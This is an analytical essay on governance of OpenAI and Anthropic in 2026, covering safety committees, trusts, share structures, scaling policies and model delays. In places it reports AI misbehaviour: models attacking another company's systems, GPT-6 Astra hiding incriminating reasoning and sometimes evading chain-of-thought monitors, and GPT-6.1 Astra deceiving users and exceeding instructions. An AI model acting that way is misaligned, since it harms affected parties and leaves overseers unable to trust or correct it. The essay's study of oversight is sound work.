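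OpenAI did not name the person or group that ordered the pause. Its announcements use "we" throughout and do not mention the SSC. Altman defended the slowdown on X, writing that OpenAI had "always said we would take action" if capabilities got ahead of safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This suggests that management made or at least supported the decision, but it does not rule out pressure from the SSC.

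The safety framework may have mattered more than any committee. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards. A written rule can restrain managers even if nobody outside their team invokes it, because employees can cite it. OpenAI would also have looked bad if it had ignored its own policy a few weeks after its models attacked another company.

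The pause was only partial. Management decided how much work had to stop, and OpenAI paused the work that lacked the new controls while continuing some training and testing that met them. Not For Private Gain describes the framework as requiring OpenAI to stop further development once a model reaches Critical. OpenAI had not yet given Astra a final rating, so continuing may have been within the rules.

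OpenAI paused despite competition, unlike the firms in the two-firm example. A few days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough and that it did not need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI said the extra security work had come at "great cost" and delayed its research.

The penalties in that example may explain why. After the attack, OpenAI risked losing the trust of customers and investors if it carried on as before, and the government had already delayed one of its models that summer. It also needed to repair systems that its models had broken into. The pause therefore shows that OpenAI could put safety work ahead of speed, but not that a governance body made it do so.

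OpenAI also gave some employees more power to stop work. Under the August rules, an automatic alert about a serious security violation goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Stopping is now the default, whereas on-call staff had earlier allowed a suspicious test to continue. For problems that develop within hours, this power probably matters more than the SSC's formal veto.

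### Restart and release

OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28, two days after it promised clearer rules on who could approve such restarts. It announced the restart in *Path to Astra* (2026) on September 1 but did not say who approved it. It also confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and said its safeguards were sufficient for release. The announcement does not mention the SSC.

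Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, explained Astra's hacking ability to reporters that day, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This doesn't show whether she had a part in the decision, because companies often ask people who didn't make a decision to explain it.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after it first raised the possibility of a Critical rating. Businesses got access first, and OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers.

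The company had some good evidence for its decision. It built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gave models a chance to attack nearby systems instead of solving a difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to attack in 56 percent of cases when it ran without the usual safeguards, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

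Other results were less reassuring. OpenAI monitors a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling this text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told the model to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. On September 9, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures did not mean the model was reliable in every setting.

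A safety committee could reasonably have approved the release on this evidence, since Astra behaved better than the model it replaced and had more safeguards. It could also reasonably have asked for more time, because one of those safeguards was becoming less dependable. Clause 11 gave the SSC the power to do either. OpenAI's announcements of September 1 and 3 don't show whether the committee considered the question.

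If the approval right works as the agreement describes, the SSC may still have approved Astra without any announcement. But OpenAI named the committee in July when it described the investigation, so it doesn't treat everything the committee does as secret, and it could easily have said that the SSC had reviewed Astra.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to hurry. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the same week, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI was trying to regain the initiative and said Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. Whether the competition affected the release date is unknown, but an independent committee would have been most useful in a week like this.

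### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not do so because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026: *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what users asked for without checking with them first.

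This is the clearest case in 2026 of OpenAI stopping a release it had already scheduled. OpenAI evidently acted on the objections to the release, whereas Google released Bard despite its reviewers' objections.

It is less clear whose objections they were. Jain spoke for the company, but Ray does not identify who made the decision. Her team may have refused to approve the model, the Safety Advisory Group may have recommended against it, or Altman may have decided alone. The SSC could have used clause 11, which fits the case well. Deception is not one of the three areas in which the framework calls for a halt to development, so a body that could look beyond the thresholds would have been especially useful.

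Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout. But in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, he said there must be a way to find out how companies make such choices, which should not depend only on a voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was more sceptical and said, "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see".

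Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's in London, found it peculiar that anyone was debating the decision. He compared GPT-6.1 Astra to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which no one would expect a manufacturer to sell. This comparison makes the decision weaker evidence of a safety body's authority. Customers don't want an assistant that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so holding back the model may also have been good for business.

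Waiting probably also hurt OpenAI less than it would have a month earlier, because GPT-6 Astra was already on the market and GPT-6.1 was only an update. The decision came amid a broader push within the industry to slow the development of autonomous systems until safety measures caught up, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). OpenAI signed the White House accord a day later. Releasing a model that week that its own staff considered deceptive would have drawn heavy criticism.

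### A part-time committee without known staff

The Not For Private Gain coalition published its review in September 2026, before OpenAI held back GPT-6.1. The review covered 20 commitments from the agreements with California and Delaware. The coalition rated five as "compliant" and eight as "presumed compliant", which mostly meant it had seen no public sign of a breach. It rated three as "potentially noncompliant" and considered the rest partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

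The SSC's power to halt releases was one of the five with the best rating. The reviewers based this rating on Kolter's testimony about delays, so it is only as reliable as his account. They also thought clause 8, which requires directors to consider only the mission, may have been breached, citing the Hugging Face incident and other problems. The incident shows that OpenAI's security was poor, but the argument for a breach is weak because on-call staff made some of the crucial decisions and nobody has shown that directors put profit ahead of safety.

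The coalition has a stronger case on resources. The SSC's members are all part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that anyone at the nonprofit works full time on overseeing the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly for its grants and general operations, and it had no chief executive. Without their own staff, the SSC's members depend on the company's employees to tell them what is going wrong, so they are likely to catch problems that the company knows about and wants to discuss, but might miss others.

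OpenAI could reply that the committee doesn't need its own researchers. When asked whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company does the safety research and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The reviewers saw this as a sign that OpenAI does not take the nonprofit's oversight seriously. But Taylor was asked about the nonprofit, so his answer reveals little about the committee. It makes sense to keep most safety researchers at the company, close to the models, but a few people who work for the committee could still check what those researchers report.

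Clause 13 of the agreement already requires the company to give the nonprofit the staff and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board has the final word if they disagree. If the SSC has no staff, that may be because the board never asked for any. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, because OpenAI has not published the contract that governs this support.

The boards also overlap almost completely, with nine of the nonprofit's ten directors serving on the company's board in September 2026. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of them, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are OpenAI customers. They joined both boards on July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Directors with commercial ties might find it harder to stop a product that their companies or the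 market are waiting for, though a customer doesn't necessarily want OpenAI to launch unsafe models, since its own business could suffer.

An overlap between the boards is useful because directors who attend the company's board meetings know more about its plans than a separate group of outsiders would. To combine this knowledge with some independence, the agreement gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have at least one director besides Kolter who serves only on the nonprofit's board. A single additional director could not outvote the others, but Kolter would no longer be the only one without a duty to the company.

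The coalition also criticizes OpenAI for rating Astra as Critical without having updated the framework, which contained no specific safeguards for models at that level. OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached it. The company therefore had to work out the safeguards, apply them and judge whether they were good enough within a few weeks, while competitors were launching their own models.

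A standard written in a calmer period could have helped the SSC resist pressure, because members who thought Astra wasn't ready could have pointed to a requirement it had failed. Without a standard, they would have had to argue that the safeguards management had just designed were inadequate. But detailed rules from 2025 might have missed what OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face attack, and the August safeguards drew on those lessons. The best solution would probably have been a written minimum that OpenAI could add to but not lower during a launch.

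OpenAI accepted part of this criticism before the review appeared. On August 18 it promised to revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment, and said it wanted to involve outside organisations. A revision could help the SSC most by stating which decisions need its approval and what happens while a decision is pending.

Clause 17 requires an annual report on the company's mission, and the first was also due about a year after the restructuring. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain in that report when the SSC had delayed or halted releases, how the committee learned of safety incidents and what resources it had. It also asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Even a short list of the delays, with their length and reasons, would let readers check Kolter's claims against actual launches.

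Kolter still chaired the SSC in September 2026, so the requests for delay had evidently not led to his removal. The committee's powers may face a harder test when OpenAI sells shares to the public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain asked the company to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights would survive the sale. The nonprofit controls the company only as long as it holds a special class of shares, which its board may decide to give up. The nonprofit would have to notify the attorney general at least 21 days before consenting to a change of control.

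## Anthropic's trust and its power to appoint directors

Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, Anthropic's main governance body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, cannot veto releases. Its power is to appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. The trust kept this power when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, while the seven founders gained a majority of the votes on almost everything else shareholders decide.

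Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors are free to put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic said this was not enough, because the legal form does not make directors accountable to the public or give them a reason to act in the public's interest. The trustees, who own no shares in the company, can remove a director who neglects its mission.

### The trustees

The trust has five seats, four of which were filled when Anthropic went public. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026, and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

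According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), sitting trustees choose new ones by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Each term lasts a year, and trustees can renew it without limit. Anthropic has said that trustees consult the company about new members, so management can give its views but apparently has no vote.

Trustees own no Anthropic shares and take no part of its profits. The company pays them only for their time (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*), so they gain nothing if a launch lifts the share price. But a trustee may still value the position, and one-year terms make it easy for the other trustees to drop a colleague who causes trouble.

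### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document in which it proposed the share sale, calls its governance structure "novel". It divides votes and profits among five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
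| T | The trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose, so the founders can pick all three if they agree. Before the share sale, investors with preferred shares elected one of the three, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Those investors lost their guaranteed seat, but the trust kept its four seats.

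According to the filing, people who buy Class A stock "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The exception is when a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, in which case its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in their joint company, while the trust's Class T share never expires. The trust could therefore become much more powerful relative to everyone else after the founders leave.

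For now, the structure strongly protects Anthropic's management from outside investors. Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company after the sale and Google 13.4 percent, by Zinner's account, but neither can use those shares to vote for directors who would launch products faster. Some of Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights over its financing and computing equipment, though Zinner points out that this doesn't mean any supplier has used those rights to apply pressure.

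The founders have commercial reasons of their own to launch quickly, and protection from shareholders does little to weaken them. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg. At the $83 price at which Anthropic sold its shares (Anthropic, 2026), each holding is worth about $20 billion, although all seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stakes. Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

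### Can anyone overrule the trust?

As Anthropic originally described the trust, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. This override probably no longer exists in the same form.

The blogger loops found no such override in the corporate charter in force in early October 2026. That charter let Anthropic turn the trust's special share into ordinary stock only if the trust and a supermajority of several classes of shareholders agreed. But loops presumed that the trust agreement, a separate document that Anthropic had not published, still contained some way for shareholders to dissolve the trust.

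Mowshowitz concluded from the later filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The Class E shares fit this conclusion, because they let employees vote on a few matters and carry no other rights. If Mowshowitz is right, at least some of the power to override the trust has moved from investors to people inside the company.

In a dispute over safety, investors would be most likely to override Anthropic's trust if it was costing them money. Founders and employees might do so to protect a chief executive they liked, and a similar alliance defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to quit, whereas Anthropic's could vote for an override. However, the founders could not remove the trust's powers alone, and employees who care about safety might refuse to help them.

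### From the trustees to a launch

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees choose directors, directors supervise the chief executive, and executives and their staff decide what to release. Trustees can also advise the company's leaders, who don't have to follow the advice.

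It isn't clear whether a release has to go before the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an "explicit mandate" for this in the prospectus. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, may add its own steps. But unless some rule requires Anthropic to bring a launch to the directors, they could learn about it as late as OpenAI's board learned about ChatGPT.

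Suppose a competitor has just announced a new model, Anthropic plans to release its own in ten days, and some employees consider the test results alarming. To stop the launch, the trustees would first have to hear about those results. The charter in force before the share sale required Anthropic to warn the trust before certain actions. loops gives two examples, transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. An ordinary product launch is neither, so the trustees might depend on a director or an executive to tell them about the results.

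If the trustees did find out, they could ask the four directors they had appointed to call a meeting and order a delay. If the other three directors supported management, all four would have to vote for the delay. The four also owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and may disagree with the trustees about a model.

The trust could remove a director who refused to help, but it could lose its majority on the board by doing so. If it removed one of its four directors without a replacement ready, the board would have three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by the founders. The charter that loops describes lets the chief executive break a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. If the trust removed all four of its directors, only those chosen by the founders would remain.

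The trustees would therefore need to have replacements ready, and the new directors would have to study the model and vote before the launch. According to Zinner, one of the four seats requires an additional approval, so the trust may be able to fill only three on its own, one short of a majority. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. In a case like this one, it could do so only if four directors acted within ten days.

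The trust would have a much better chance in a slower dispute. If Anthropic repeatedly released models too early, the trustees could spend several months finding directors who would insist on seeing test results before every launch. They could also object publicly or resign, as Axon's advisers did. A protest by a former Federal Reserve chair would get a lot of attention, and now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, it could cost the founders money within hours.

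### A majority that lasted a few weeks

The trust's appointees did not make up a majority of the board until April 2026. They included Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur. When Anthropic announced that Chris Liddell, who had worked in technology and public service, was joining the board, it did not say that the trust had appointed him, but loops worked out by elimination that he held one of the trust's seats. The fourth appointee was Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that his appointment gave directors chosen by the trust a majority.

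Kreps resigned in May after two years on the board, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. The trust had not replaced him by October 7, so for more than four months the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Dario Amodei, the chief executive, able to break a tie. During those months Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, a sale that was bound to affect the trust's position.

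The trust's strongest power is to fill these seats, but it went months without filling a vacancy. Finding a good director takes time, and a poor choice made quickly could have done more harm than an empty seat. The delay also gives some idea of how long a replacement might take if the trustees ever removed a director during a dispute.

The trust and management have had no public clash like the one at OpenAI in 2023. Management has welcomed the trust's choices, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chair of its board, publicly praised Liddell, Bernanke and Stubbs. Appointing a director whom the founders had tried to keep out would be much better evidence of the trust's independence. The trustees may have influenced decisions through private advice, but it is hard for outsiders to credit them for it.

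### Is the power to appoint enough?

The best argument for the trust is that it may influence the company without a public fight. Directors know the trustees can remove them, so they have a reason to take the mission seriously even if the trustees never mention a particular product. The trustees can also change the board one seat at a time. Few employees would threaten to quit over the replacement of one director, whereas most of OpenAI's staff did so when its old board suddenly fired a popular chief executive.

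The trust's power to appoint directors can check management only if the trustees are willing to choose directors who might resist it. Frazier called Anthropic's arrangements "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen", but also "a gamble of sorts on the character" of the five trustees. The founders helped select the first trustees, which Frazier thought could either help preserve Anthropic's mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. Those early choices could have a lasting effect, since trustees pick their own successors.

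Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He reports to Daniela Amodei, according to *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (Constantin, 2026). Even if Cuéllar was independent until the day he left, trustees who can move directly into senior jobs at Anthropic have a reason to stay on good terms with the people they are supposed to check.

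Stubbs had a much weaker connection to the company. As an adviser at Harvard, he helped professors get access to AI models, including Anthropic's Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). Harvard was a customer and also offered other companies' models, so this gave him little reason to favour Anthropic.

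Anthropic (2026) argues that the trustees are independent because they hold no equity and are separate from its management and investors. It describes the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The ban on equity is a real safeguard, but trustees could still be influenced by the prospect of a future job at Anthropic. Requiring former trustees to wait two years before working there would address that problem directly, though it would make some good candidates less willing to serve.

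Mowshowitz objects instead that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. Anthropic's filing lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended areas of expertise. Yet the four trustees are best known for their work in global health, national security, economics and physics, and the directors they have chosen come mostly from business.

Anthropic says it chooses trustees for their expertise in many areas. This is reasonable for a body that mainly appoints directors, because judging whether somebody will stand up to a chief executive doesn't require knowing how to test a model. Bernanke has also made decisions in a crisis, which most AI researchers haven't. But if the trustees had to decide whether a launch was dangerous enough to justify replacing a director, their backgrounds would matter more, and they would need technical advice from someone who didn't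 report to the executives planning the launch.

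## Anthropic's safety policy: what was promised, changed and kept

Anthropic's directors can judge each model against a written safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It gave up that general promise in February 2026, mainly because of what its rivals might do. But in the same year it refused the US military's terms, restricted a powerful model and delayed training the next one.

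### The promise of 2023

The policy deals only with catastrophes, such as an AI model directly causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A program that only plays chess would be ASL-1. Anthropic put Claude 2, its main model at the time, at ASL-2, which is for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with tools like search engines, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help.

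Each level required safeguards for possessing a model and for using it. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to have security that would probably stop criminals and terrorists from stealing it. It could deploy the model only if leading experts had tried and failed to get dangerous help from it. Anthropic also promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, so that its rules would stay one level ahead of its models.

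Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, had grown fourfold. To leave a safety margin, it aimed to set the warning threshold at a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. A model just below the threshold at one test would therefore be at most four times the threshold at the next, still short of the danger point. If a model triggered the warning and the safeguards for the next level weren't ready, Anthropic had to stop training and investigate.

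Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models or delay their deployment whenever it could not comply with the policy's safety procedures, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In announcing the policy, Anthropic compared it to the testing of cars and aircraft before they go on the market. However, nobody outside Anthropic could enforce the policy, while regulators can ground an aircraft.

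Anthropic's board approved the policy and could change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The policy also allowed a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe with AI. Anthropic said it would loosen the policy in this way only in consultation with governments, and would explain its case publicly as far as possible.

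In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its fixed tests with a more flexible assessment and allowed up to six months between some evaluations. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect in May of that year, was still a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

### What changed in February 2026

The third major version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and many of the strictest safeguards are now only recommendations.

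| Subject | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall behind | Pause training or delay deployment | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| Rivals have dangerous models | No excuse for Anthropic to have one | Anthropic may take this into account when judging its own risk |
| Future safeguards | Required controls, defined one level ahead | Public goals, which Anthropic can change |
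| Money for a pause | Anthropic plans its finances to allow one | No such commitment |
| Reporting | Test results, published where possible | Risk Reports every three to six months, some with outside review |
| Who applies the policy | A Responsible Scaling Officer, who reports to the board and the trust | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who changes the policy | The board, after consulting the trust | The board, in consultation with the trust |

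Anthropic's own plans differ most from its recommendations for models that could automate most AI research. It recommends that any company with such a model make a strong argument that even spies from a leading state could not steal it. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, which might not achieve that level of protection.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. It makes no promise to wait in the situation where a promise would be hardest to keep, a close race with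 even one competitor that lacks strong safeguards.

The new policy is stronger on disclosure. Anthropic's regular staff can read the full Risk Reports, so they can notice if the public version leaves out something important. An outside reviewer must examine any report that covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. Anthropic also promised that an outside party would check about once a year whether it had followed its own procedures. It kept its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons.

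### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic said that catastrophic risk depends on all the leading developers together. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen" but withdrew the promise because it considered the situation likely enough to prepare for.

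Gan's model of competing labs gives this argument some support, because when one lab in the model slows down alone, its rivals slow only partway. Anthropic also had a practical reason for the change, which was that it had found lists of required controls for future models too rigid. It now prefers to ask what a developer must be able to argue about a model's risk.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "hard commitments". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the 2023 escape clause was much narrower, because it described an imminent global catastrophe rather than ordinary competition with less careful companies.

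Karnofsky is right that the promise was never legally binding, but that makes the objection to the policy more serious, because outsiders can't rely much on a promise that a company can withdraw as soon as it looks burdensome. The change may also matter beyond Anthropic. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, policies of this kind have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

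The new treatment of rivals' models raises a harder problem. If four companies each have a model that could help a terrorist build a biological weapon, each can argue that withdrawing its own would barely reduce the danger, because the terrorist could use one of the other three. All four models then stay on the market, although the world would be much safer if all four were withdrawn. The 2023 policy required Anthropic to ignore other companies' language models when it assessed its own, to avoid a "race to the bottom".

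Anthropic can reply that it now openly admits how comparisons with competitors affect its decisions. If it relies on such a comparison, it must describe its competitors' safeguards, explain the benefits of going ahead and list what it has done to warn the public. These requirements make the argument easier to criticise but don't stop Anthropic from using it.

### The part of the board and the trust

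The policy required board approval for the February revision but gave the trust only a right to be consulted. Directors chosen by the trust were not yet a majority, so the trustees could not have blocked the change through their appointees alone.

The revision gave the trustees one new power, which is close to a veto over some releases. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report, decide what it means for development and deployment, and inform the board and the trust afterwards. But if a comparison with rivals' models plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must approve the report.

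This power has two weaknesses. Management writes the Risk Report, so it has a lot of influence over whether the comparison appears to play a "major role". The board can also remove the requirement by changing the policy, again after only consulting the trust. The policy changes often. The version history in the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four revisions after February. Small updates are sensible when models improve quickly, but part-time trustees may struggle to keep track of them.

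### The dispute with the Pentagon

In the same week that Anthropic loosened its safety policy, it kept its commitment to two limits on the US Department of War's use of Claude. The company supplied Claude to the department but did not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses. Amodei announced on February 26 that the company could not in good conscience agree.

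In response, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department, though Altman said the agreement included similar limits.

Anthropic sued. On March 26 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. But on April 8 a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate supply-chain designation while it considered that case. Neither ruling required Anthropic to remove its limits, but the company faced months of legal uncertainty for keeping them.

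This is good evidence that a company can keep a stated commitment even when it has a lot to lose. A rival was ready to take the business, and the customer could punish Anthropic in ways that no ordinary customer can. But the dispute was about how a customer could use a model, so it isn't evidence of whether Anthropic would have held back the model itself. Amodei, the chief executive, was the public face of the decision rather than the board or the trust, and he announced it under his own name. The directors may have supported him.

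### Mythos and the value of a lead

In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Amodei later said that Anthropic first had models of this class in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reported Amodei's estimate that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

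Amodei gave this account in October while defending Anthropic against Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, so he had a reason to emphasise the cost. Four months probably also overstates the delay, because any company needs some time to test a new model and prepare its launch, and only about two of those months came after the restricted release. A limited launch may also have had commercial benefits, such as avoiding blame for a major cyberattack.

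Still, Anthropic gave defenders a head start with Mythos, a model it could have sold to everyone. It said that by October the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Defenders therefore had limited time to find and repair flaws before many more people could get similar help.

The restriction on Mythos went beyond the February safety policy. The policy's table of dangerous capabilities covered chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but had no separate threshold for hacking. Anthropic's leaders apparently chose to restrict Mythos without a specific rule requiring it. Amodei listed the choice among nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially, and there is no public sign that the board or the trust ordered it.

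Competitive pressure did not override safety in this case, but Anthropic was also several months ahead. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, when all teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team takes as much care as its lead allows. Anthropic used part of its lead to work on safeguards, which fits that pattern. It would be more surprising if a company did the same just after a rival had overtaken it.

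### After Astra

Anthropic was in a weaker position in September. Nine days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry must improve AI models more slowly. On September 18 Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the discussions, that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter Astra's momentum.

*Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, described a possible release before the company sold shares to the public. One source said Anthropic was evaluating the model's safety as part of its deliberations. Anthropic declined to comment. The story does not establish that Anthropic planned to launch faster than it otherwise would have.

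Anthropic was certainly under commercial pressure. Astra accounted for about 13 percent of the business spending on AI that the expenses company Ramp tracked, compared with 8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many models, users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years. Some potential investors were reconsidering their view of Anthropic as the leader in selling AI to businesses.

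Launching a model under these conditions would not necessarily contradict Amodei's essay, because he had asked the whole industry to slow down and had not promised that Anthropic would stop alone. But a company can call for an industry-wide slowdown while giving up little itself.

### METR's review

On October 20, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

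METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

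This kind of reassurance can quickly become outdated. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, each stronger model weakens the case that the risk is low, unless Anthropic's safeguards and testing also improve.

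Under its earlier name, ARC Evals, METR gave Anthropic "substantial advice" on the 2023 policy, and Anthropic invited it to examine internal data and interview staff. That it criticised the report sharply despite these ties is a good sign of its independence. But METR could only publish its opinion, not delay a model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decided whether the risk assessment was good enough.

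In the autumn Anthropic also said it had reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if it reached a new safety level without the required safeguards. The February policy required fuller reporting and made outside review compulsory in some cases. It only recommended the strongest safeguards, but Anthropic then delayed a model anyway.

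### What Anthropic delayed in November

On November 30, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced several steps to slow the company down. News reports differed on what the steps were. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (ABC News and Lotz, 2026) described a delay in training. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in releases, and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported a six-week delay to a release.

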